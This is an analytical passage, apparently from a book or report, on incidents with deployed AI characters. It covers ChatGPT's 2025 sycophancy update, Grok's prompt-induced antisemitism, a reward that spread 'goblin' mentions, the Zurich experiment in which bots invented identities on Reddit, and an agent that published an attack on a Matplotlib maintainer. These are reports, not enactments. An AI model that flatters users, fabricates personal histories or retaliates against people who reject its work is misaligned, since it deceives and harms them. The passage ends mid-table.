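The reasons to withdraw GPT-4o included its flattering update of April 2025 and lawsuits against OpenAI from several families, who alleged that the model had encouraged suicides or delusions. OpenAI has denied responsibility in the first of those cases. If a character does sometimes lead people into danger, it endangers more of them every month it stays online. The people it harms may also be the least likely to ask for its removal, like the Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' data who had adopted false beliefs. An operator can therefore learn from a petition to save a character that people are attached to it, but very little about whether it is safe for them.

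But attachment also means that suddenly removing a character can hurt users, especially those who rely on it most. Some of them will be the same isolated or depressed users whom the operator is trying to protect. Knox and colleagues suggest that where a companion has become part of someone's treatment or support, its loss could contribute to a death. They offer no case of this, and it remains a hypothesis. The two kinds of harm are also hard to compare. Suppose that keeping a character leads to serious harm for 50 people in a year, and that removing it leaves 100,000 people miserable for a fortnight. Most people would choose to remove it. An operator, however, usually knows neither number, and sees only the people upset by the removal, because they complain.

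Operators can make parting with a character easier for users. They can give notice, let people export their conversations and, as Knox and colleagues propose, set aside money to keep a service running or promise in advance to publish its code. They can also write an ending for the character. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and moved away, which gave children a happier reason to stop playing than a death would have. It is not known whether a gentle ending helps an adult who has lost a companion of several years. An operator could test this by randomly assigning users to a sudden or a gradual change, but that would expose the first group to the distress the operator wants to prevent.

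A narrower repair may often be better than removal. In Juneja and Lomidze's data, only 193 of the simulated users' 1,674 messages announced a dangerous plan, but by the published counts, replies to those messages made up more than half of Replika's harmful replies. An operator that changed only those replies would leave most of the companion's behaviour unchanged, but would miss slower cases, such as a user who gradually stops seeing anyone else. Luka also removed only one kind of conversation in February 2023, and that convinced many people that their companion was gone.

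## 2025–2026: Personality changes caused by new training and new instructions

Luka meant to change Replika in February 2023. Operators also change a character's personality by accident, when they retrain a model or edit its instructions for some other purpose. Unlike character drift, such a change is there from the first message. OpenAI and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, have published explanations of several of these accidents. Outsiders can't see the training rewards or the code, so they depend heavily on these explanations, even though the companies at fault wrote them.

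### ChatGPT becomes a flatterer

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version flattered people. A week later, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

This was a routine update. OpenAI had made five major ones since May 2024, each time testing many small changes to the training separately and then combining them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

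OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user shows ChatGPT a bad business plan. A frank reply would score 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering one would score 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on thumbs, the total is

(1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score.

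The frank reply scores higher than the flattering one as long as w is below one third. At 0.2 it scores 0.74 to the flattering reply's 0.66, and at 0.4 it scores 0.68 to 0.72. Suppose w starts at 0.1, and two separate changes each raise it by 0.15. Either change alone raises w to 0.25, where the frank reply still scores higher, so testing the changes one at a time would not reveal a problem. Together they raise w to 0.4, and the training begins to favour flattery.

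OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a test that would have shown how much that reward contributed to the change.

The update also passed the tests on the combined model. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. The tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, based on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. But the training had just rewarded replies that earned a thumbs-up, so the new version was likely to score well on thumbs ratings whether or not its replies were good for people.

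Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to good quantitative results than to the testers' unease, and has since called this the wrong decision. It was understandable, since a company that held back a release whenever a tester felt vaguely uneasy would release very little.

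OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday had seen enough to act. The repair was simple because the earlier model still existed. Changing the release process took more work. OpenAI said that problems with personality, deception or reliability could now block a release even if nobody could measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests, planned an optional trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. (It had not announced this one in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.)

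In its first, shorter account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Willison (2025) found the first account thin but compared the longer one to a good post-mortem of a service outage. OpenAI later changed the training as well. According to the references in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), the GPT-5 system card documents a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

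### How far user approval explains sycophancy

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three open models, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training, to test whether models flatter people because people reward flattery. They checked whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it agrees with a user's stated opinions, and whether it flatters people who ask for advice.

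The table shows how often each model sided with the user's opinion when it had two options. Picking at random would give about 50%.

| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Preference training teaches a model which of two replies people prefer. Across the three models and three tests, it raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before this stage. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on answers that software can check, which has no obvious connection with pleasing people.

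These results can be reconciled with OpenAI's account. If the main reward had been limiting sycophancy, GPT-4o already had the tendency, and the thumbs reward could have strengthened it without creating it. Yang and colleagues also did not test a reward based on ratings from a product's own users.

Users don't always approve of more flattery, either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot a little less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points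 less likely to want it again.

Several differences may explain why this result seems to contradict OpenAI's A/B test. OpenAI's users were judging a whole update, including any improvements from fresher data. The sycophantic chatbot in the experiment was more extreme than any of the 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, so people may like flattery only in moderation. The subject probably matters too, since few people care as much about a portfolio exercise as about a family quarrel. OpenAI said the incident had made it recognise how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

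The experiment also suggests that a biased adviser can still be useful. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn something from the arguments and discount the flattery they have come to expect. If so, a sudden increase in flattery like the one in April 2025 is worse than the same amount from a character that has always flattered that much, because users have not yet learned to discount it.

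All 102 models leaned towards the user. They came from 17 companies and included those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024, so the industry's models have not clearly improved or worsened since the GPT-4o update. The researchers tested the models through developer APIs, with the same system prompt for each. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared APIs with the public chat pages for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and found that social sycophancy differed between them. A deployed character may therefore be more or less sycophantic than a test of its underlying model suggests.

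An operator may measure an increase in sycophancy and still release the model. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a test in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. Grok 4 went along with such suggestions 7% of the time, while Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't. xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to be less sycophantic and wrote that this training worked, but it released the model with a rate about three times as high as Grok 4's.

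Users preferred Grok 4.1 to the old version in 64.78% of blind comparisons on live traffic, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Hails Major Leap Forward With Grok 4.1 Update*. xAI's announcement, quoted in OODA Loop's *Grok 4.1*, says the company used reinforcement learning to improve Grok's style and personality, with other AI models as judges. An April 2026 *Nature* paper, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. This may have happened here, but the model card doesn't give a cause for the increase.

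### Goblins

OpenAI's next published case concerned ChatGPT joking too often about goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says that the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

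With GPT-5.4 the creatures multiplied, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose among several personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the difference in rate:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

So Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. If 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions, 200 would be in the 2,500 Nerdy responses, or one for every 12 or 13 responses. The other 100 would be spread over 97,500 responses, or about one per thousand. A third of all goblin mentions still occurred in conversations with users who had never chosen Nerdy.

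The Nerdy system prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It explains some whimsy, but the parts that OpenAI published don't mention goblins. To find out whether training was responsible, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For the same task, they compared replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies that didn't, and looked at how each reward had scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the replies with creatures in them. (This is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were.)

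Comparing replies to the same task was a good choice. If staff had compared all replies that mentioned goblins with all replies that didn't, they might have found only that Nerdy tasks got higher scores and also led to more mentions of goblins.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why goblins also appeared without it. Staff tracked how often the words appeared during training and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. If goblins became five times as common with the prompt, they became roughly five times as common without it, though from a much lower starting point. Because equal growth leaves the ratio between the two settings unchanged, the factor of 78 probably comes more from the prompt, or from earlier training, than from this round of training.

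OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the replies that earn the reward contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the replies it writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those replies as fine-tuning examples.
5. The model becomes even more comfortable with the word.

Reinforcement learning changes the same model that answers everyone, so a habit can spread even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the model's own replies gives it another way to spread. A reply that was rewarded for mentioning a goblin in a Nerdy conversation can become a training example of good writing in general. XiaoIce's team had also reused the character's old replies, but it could remove one by deleting it from the database. A habit that a model has learned from thousands of examples can't be removed that way.

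GPT-5.5 still had the habit because it had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. But a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples turned up many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

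This is the clearest sign that the habit had persisted beyond its original setting. However, OpenAI does not separate the effect of the fine-tuning examples from the effect of any rewards still in use when GPT-5.5's training began. To do so, it would have had to train a second copy of the model without those examples. Instead, it added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of goblins and published a command for users who wanted them back.

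### Grok's instructions

xAI traced Grok's failures in May and July 2025 to its instructions, not to retraining. On the social network X, users can tag Grok in a public thread and it will reply there. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the system prompt for these replies so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic. It started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when people asked about a baseball player's salary or a picture of a dog. When users objected, it apologised and did it again, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

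A New York Times reporter, Aric Toler, was the first to document the pattern. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company then called the change unauthorised and said that the person who made it had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent staff from changing them without a review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what happened to the person responsible. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok was briefly told to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation.

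On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of the changed prompt, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. xAI had not confirmed this explanation. If it is correct, an instruction about one subject changed answers about another, much as the Nerdy reward did, but within a day and without any training.

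At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated the code that prepares posts on X for Grok and accidentally added old instructions to the prompt. The next day Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI turned off Grok's replies on X that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. The language model itself had not changed, and xAI's other services were unaffected.

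To find the cause, xAI ran experiments that included removing parts of the added text. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three instructions xAI blamed. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending politically correct people. Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply like a human, "keep it engaging", and not repeat information already in the post.

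These instructions do much more harm together than separately. Suppose someone posts an antisemitic joke and tags Grok, which receives the thread along with its instructions. To match the tone, Grok has to be antisemitic too, and because it is told not to repeat the post, it has to add something new. A short refusal would not be engaging or match the tone. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next person to tag it starts with a more hateful conversation. xAI acknowledged that the instructions made Grok reinforce hate speech already in a thread and sometimes prioritize an engaging answer over its values.

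Bing Chat had also picked up its users' tone, but Microsoft described that as a tendency of the model. xAI had instructed Grok to match its users' tone, and Grok's audience included people who wanted it to say vile things. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is partly true, but Grok also made some of its Nazi references unprompted.

xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system that had added them, and tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. It also added monitoring and new checks before release.

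The old code may have caused Grok's praise of Hitler, but it may not fully explain it, because it was not xAI's only attempt that month to make Grok less politically correct. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's published system prompt to say that Grok should "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact. A version of that line that asked for evidence to support such claims remained in the prompt after the incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The New York Times put political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that, by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them, The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports.

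When asked for its surname, the new Grok 4 searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" posts and answered "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk thought. Willison quotes xAI's explanation and the line it added to the prompt, instructing Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI.

In November 2025 Grok began praising Musk extravagantly, ranking him above LeBron James for fitness and Albert Einstein for intelligence. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", and xAI appeared to be deleting the posts, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. This resembles the earlier incidents, but without a post-mortem an outsider can't tell whether an instruction, training or the users caused it. IBTimes UK (2026) reports that in August 2026 users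 got Grok to repeat offensive text from their own profiles, a failure more like Tay's than like one caused by a change of instructions.

### Catching a change before release

| Fault | What the operator changed | Who noticed | In public use | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | Training rewards | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | About five days | Return to the old model |
| Goblins | Reward for one personality | Users and a safety researcher | More than four months | Removed reward, filtered data, an added instruction |
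| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Users and a reporter | A few hours | Return to the old prompt |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that adds instructions | xAI, the next morning | 16 hours | Deleted instructions, rebuilt system |

A faulty instruction stops affecting a character once the operator deletes it, unless the character can still find its effects by searching. A trained habit can survive in saved replies and pass to the next model. OpenAI avoided this with the flattery update because it could go back to a model that had not been trained with the new reward. By the time OpenAI understood the cause of the goblin habit, it was already training the next model.

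The May change to Grok would have been the easiest to catch. Grok was giving political answers to questions about baseball, so a few dozen ordinary questions would have exposed the problem within minutes. But someone had bypassed the review, so a test would have helped only if it could not be skipped too. The best protection is software that blocks a new prompt until a second person has approved it and the test has run.

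xAI had the means to catch the July fault too. It already tested new models and system prompts, but the old instructions came in through other code. Testing exactly what the model receives, after all the software has added its parts, would have covered that. The method of Williams and colleagues, which has a new version write the next reply in real conversations, would suit Grok well if the sample included hostile threads. xAI ran simulations of this kind after the incident, so it could presumably have run them before.

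OpenAI could have caught the flattery with a suitable test, since researchers had published sycophancy tests by 2023. It would also have needed to decide beforehand how much flattery was too much. Without such a limit, a company can measure sycophancy and still release the model, as xAI did with Grok 4.1.

The goblins are the hardest case, because nobody would think to test for them. An operator could instead have the old and new models answer the same prompts and count how often each word appears. This takes a large sample. Suppose the old model uses "goblin" once in 2,000 replies, and the new one uses it 175% more often. With 20,000 replies from each, the operator would expect about 10 goblins from the old model and 27 or 28 from the new one. Chance rarely produces a gap that large in any one word, but an operator who checks 50,000 words would probably find many gaps just as unlikely. With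 200,000 replies from each, the counts would be about 100 and 275, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Someone would still have to decide whether the increase mattered, and OpenAI was not especially worried when it saw the real figure in November.

Post-mortems can help with such decisions by showing other operators which small signs came before a large problem, but they are less reliable as evidence that a company has solved it. In May 2025 xAI promised to tighten reviews, publish its prompts and monitor Grok constantly. Less than eight weeks later, an update added instructions by a different route, and Grok's replies stayed online for 16 hours. The May remedies dealt with employees editing the prompt, but the July fault came from code that changed it unintentionally.

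## 2025–2026: AI characters posting in communities that did not choose them

Grok's replies on X reach everyone in a thread, but usually at least one person has asked for them. Other operators have put characters into communities where nobody asked for them.

If Bram, the teasing baker, annoys a user in a private chat, she can close the app, and nobody else has read what he wrote. If his operator instead has him reply to posts on a forum for amateur bakers, a member who posts a picture of a flat loaf, hoping for help from other members, may get a joke from Bram. Hundreds of people may read it, and some may spend an evening arguing with him. To get away from him for good, they might have to leave the forum and people they have known there for years. The forum also has its own rules and volunteers who enforce them. Isbell spent months learning such rules in LambdaMOO before his team introduced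 Cobot, but some later operators did not learn a community's rules first.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post comments there written by language models. They didn't tell the members, the moderators or Reddit. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas.

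The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they produced the comments. Software discarded posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to one of three versions:

- The generic version saw only the post.
- The personalised version also received guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
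- The "community aligned" version was a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on old comments that had earned deltas. The researchers hoped it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten norms.

For each post, the software generated sixteen replies, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. The winner was usually posted after about 15 minutes. According to the draft, a researcher reviewed every comment to make sure nothing harmful appeared.

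Many comments included invented personal histories. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another posed as a Black man criticising the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter (404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces all three). An account that opposed a ban on paid surrogacy claimed to have been a surrogate mother. All of these comments passed review, as did one arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

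Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. They used a language model to label the comments, and it marked 42.9% as containing a first-person claim to some identity. The label covers nationality and profession as well as trauma, so many of these claims were milder than the examples above. But even a mild claim such as "as a nurse" is false when a language model writes it.

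It isn't clear whether anyone told the models to invent identities, but the tournament could have encouraged it without an instruction. If one of sixteen drafts opens with a painful personal story and the judge ranks that draft most persuasive, the story gets posted. Chai's reward model similarly picked among four drafts, but with a different goal.

### Deltas and what they measured

| Version | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
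|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised version's rate was higher than that of about 99% of the forum's regular commenters. To personalise the replies, the researchers had searched strangers' posting histories for their ethnicity and politics, but this made little or no difference, since the gap between 18% and 17% is well within chance.

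These percentages cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on in the period the draft describes, because the researchers excluded every post that somebody later deleted. The exclusion probably raises the rate, since an author who deletes a post soon after writing it has little chance to award a delta. If the three versions had equal shares of the 478 posts, they earned about 70 deltas in total. Even if the deleted posts produced none, the rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate.

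Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, object that the study didn't control for bots and trolls, so some of the users it persuaded may have been language models. A delta is only a public acknowledgement of being persuaded, often made soon after reading the comment. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that the accounts were better than most people at earning deltas, but much weaker evidence that they changed opinions lastingly.

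The version trained on forum comments that had earned deltas did worst. This may be due to the model rather than the training method, since this version used only GPT-4o while the other two drew on three different models. Its confidence interval also overlaps slightly with theirs. But this training could not have taught it the most important rule here, that it should not post in the forum at all, because humans presumably wrote the comments and so they contained no examples of members rejecting a bot.

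The forum banned bots and required people to disclose AI-generated text. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had also broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Yet the accounts had collected more than 10,000 points of "comment karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. An operator could not take this karma as a sign that the community welcomed the accounts, because members thought people had written the comments. They upvoted a survivor's story without knowing that a program had made it up.

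The draft also reports that no member ever suggested the comments came from AI, and treats this as a sign of how easily such accounts could blend in. Reddit's software detected more than its users did. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the company said it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. Alpert and Adams write that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, and ask why the other 13 stayed up.

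### The complaint and the replies to it

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, asking for a public apology and for the study to stay unpublished, and then told the members about the experiment on 26 April.

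Part of the complaint concerned the ethics review. The researchers had approached a faculty ethics committee in April 2024 about a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised them to justify the approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice was not binding. The moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, added that the researchers had first planned values-based arguments and switched to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

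The researchers had also falsely told the profiling model in its prompt that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and instructed it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

The university gave the project's leader a formal warning but at first declined to stop publication, because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers apologised to the members, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The university, which did not name the researchers, said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments on them.

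The researchers' main defence was that people behave differently when they know they are talking to an AI or taking part in an experiment. That is a real problem for research on persuasion, and people who run covert accounts for political ends don't ask permission. The researchers also argued, in answers that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that they had honoured the spirit of the ban on bots, presumably because a person had checked every comment.

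The researchers could have asked the moderators for permission without telling the members. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, distinguishes individual consent from community permission in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). An ethics committee can sometimes let researchers go without individual consent if the risk is low, no other method would work and the knowledge justifies it. The researchers must then tell people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. A researcher who wants to study pupils also asks the school first, and Hurst thinks the moderators had a similar role. She doubts that a committee could have predicted the invented trauma therapist, but thinks the therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category.

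The moderators would very likely have refused, which is a reason to use another method. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. In the experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people agreed to take part and then talked by text without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. Volunteers for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) agreed in advance that they might see persuasive information, and software alerted the researchers to any unsafe exchange. These methods are somewhat less realistic because volunteers differ from an ordinary forum audience, but they avoid leaving four million people unsure which of their past conversations were real.

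That loss of trust harms the group, including members who never encountered one of the accounts, and reviewers who consider one participant at a time can miss it. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted by Retraction Watch, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

### Meta's labelled profiles

Unlike the Zurich accounts, Meta's AI-run profiles on Instagram and Facebook disclosed that they were AI, with the label "AI managed by Meta". They had names, pictures and life stories. "Liv" described herself as a Black, queer mother of two, and "Grandpa Brian" described himself as a retired African American.

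Few people noticed Meta's AI profiles until around New Year 2025, when Connor Hayes, a Meta executive, told the Financial Times that the company expected AI accounts to exist on its platforms much as ordinary accounts do. GZERO Media quotes Hayes as saying that these accounts would have "bios and profile pictures" and share their own content. People then went looking and found the old profiles. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the profiles had been up for well over a year and had stopped posting ten months earlier because users almost universally ignored them.

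Journalists then questioned the characters. Liv told the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah that none of her creators were Black. She had told a white friend of Attiah's that she was Italian American, and explained that her creators had made white the "default or neutral identity" (Fortune (2025)). These answers are good evidence that Liv's identity changed with her audience. They are not reliable evidence about Meta's staff or design, because a language model can invent an account of its origins.

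Meta deleted the profiles within days. Gülen (2025), in *Meta AI profiles deleted after shocking user interactions go viral*, mentions both the controversy and bugs with blocking. Blocking matters more in a shared space than in an app because it lets a person avoid a character without leaving the community.

The label prevented the Zurich kind of deception, since anyone who read it knew that Liv was software. It didn't settle whether a company should give software the identity of a Black mother, or whether people wanted such accounts among their friends' posts. People showed clearly enough that they didn't want the accounts by ignoring them, but this caused no trouble for Meta, and the profiles stayed up for ten months after they stopped posting.

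### An agent that attacked a maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent called "MJ Rathbun" proposed a small speed improvement to it on GitHub, using the account crabby-rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work by itself for long periods. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, about 1,100 words long, that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

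In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, so that volunteers don't have to deal with a flood of it. This task also carried the label "good first issue". The maintainers reserve such tasks for new programmers, and Shambaugh had spent longer describing the problem than it would have taken to fix it. The aim was to teach someone and perhaps gain a contributor. The agent treated the task as a piece of code to improve, and by that standard a rejection made no sense. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth having from anyone.)

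The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, which The Decoder reproduces in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The file described the agent as important and a "scientific programming God". It included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech, as well as the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, and allowed everything else. The file contained no trick for getting around a model's safety training.

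These lines could plausibly produce the post, because an agent told to stand its ground when it is right may take a rejection as bullying if it believes it is right about the code. As with Grok's instructions of July 2025, each line is fairly harmless alone. The rule against being an asshole was too vague to help, because people who think they are exposing an injustice don't think they are being assholes.

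The operator wrote only part of the file. OpenClaw's default version includes the words "You're becoming someone" and an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is. In remarks quoted on Hacker News, the operator reported not knowing which model had added or changed some lines, including "Don't stand down" and the one about free speech. The operator had connected the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and suspected that the file had changed there. If so, the agent helped write the instructions that led to the post, and nobody checked them.

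The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. By this account, the agent searched for projects and submitted code on a schedule, and the operator's messages were mostly short, such as "Respond how you want." The operator claimed not to have ordered the post or read it beforehand. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, but left it running for six more days.

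Nearly all of this comes from the operator, who had an obvious reason to play down their part. Shambaugh believes the agent probably wrote the post unprompted. Gizmodo was more sceptical of the news coverage, noting that the agent's other blog posts read as if someone had told it to find an insight in every bug fix. An agent already instructed to blog about its work needs little further prompting to blog about a rejection. Putting the agent through the same rejection many times, with and without the suspect lines in its file, would show how much those lines mattered. xAI did something similar with Grok, but it would be harder here because the operator switched between several companies' models, partly so that no one company could see everything the agent did.

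Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether a person ordered the attack, since targeted abuse has become easy to carry out and hard to trace. That is right for the victim, but the cause matters a good deal to an operator trying to prevent another attack. Requiring approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person could prevent attacks that result from an operator's carelessness, but a malicious operator would approve the post.

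About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than the full discussion. Then the news site Ars Technica ran a story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh, who had never chosen to talk to either system. Ars Technica withdrew the story and admitted the error.

### An audience that came by choice

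Neuro-sama, an animated character operated by a programmer known as Vedal, also performs in front of a crowd, but in her own space. She sings, plays games and answers viewers' messages aloud on the livestreaming site Twitch. Her viewers know that she is an AI, and for many that is the attraction.

In January 2023, a few weeks after Neuro-sama's debut, Twitch suspended her channel for two weeks for hateful conduct. Clips of her casting doubt on the Holocaust had been circulating, though Twitch did not publicly identify the remark that led to the suspension. Her creator, Vedal, said he was strengthening her filters and selecting her training data by hand, and she returned. Having a willing audience did not prevent her from repeating one of Tay's best-known failures, and those viewers could not consent for the people elsewhere who saw the clips. But Twitch had the power to suspend her, and Vedal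 was publicly known as the person who could change her.

*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025) studies the fans of an AI streamer and presents them as people who help to create her. In a questionnaire, fans reported whether the way the community interacts with the AI had first attracted them, and whether they could predict how she would answer a question. Viewers shape the show directly, because what she says depends on what they type in the live chat, but a survey of fans can't measure whether they change her lasting personality. It also misses people who stopped watching. Fans who enjoy provoking her are consenting to a kind of conversation that members of a debating forum or a software project never asked for.

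### Who may take part

| Character | Disclosed as AI | Permission | Operator people could reach | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
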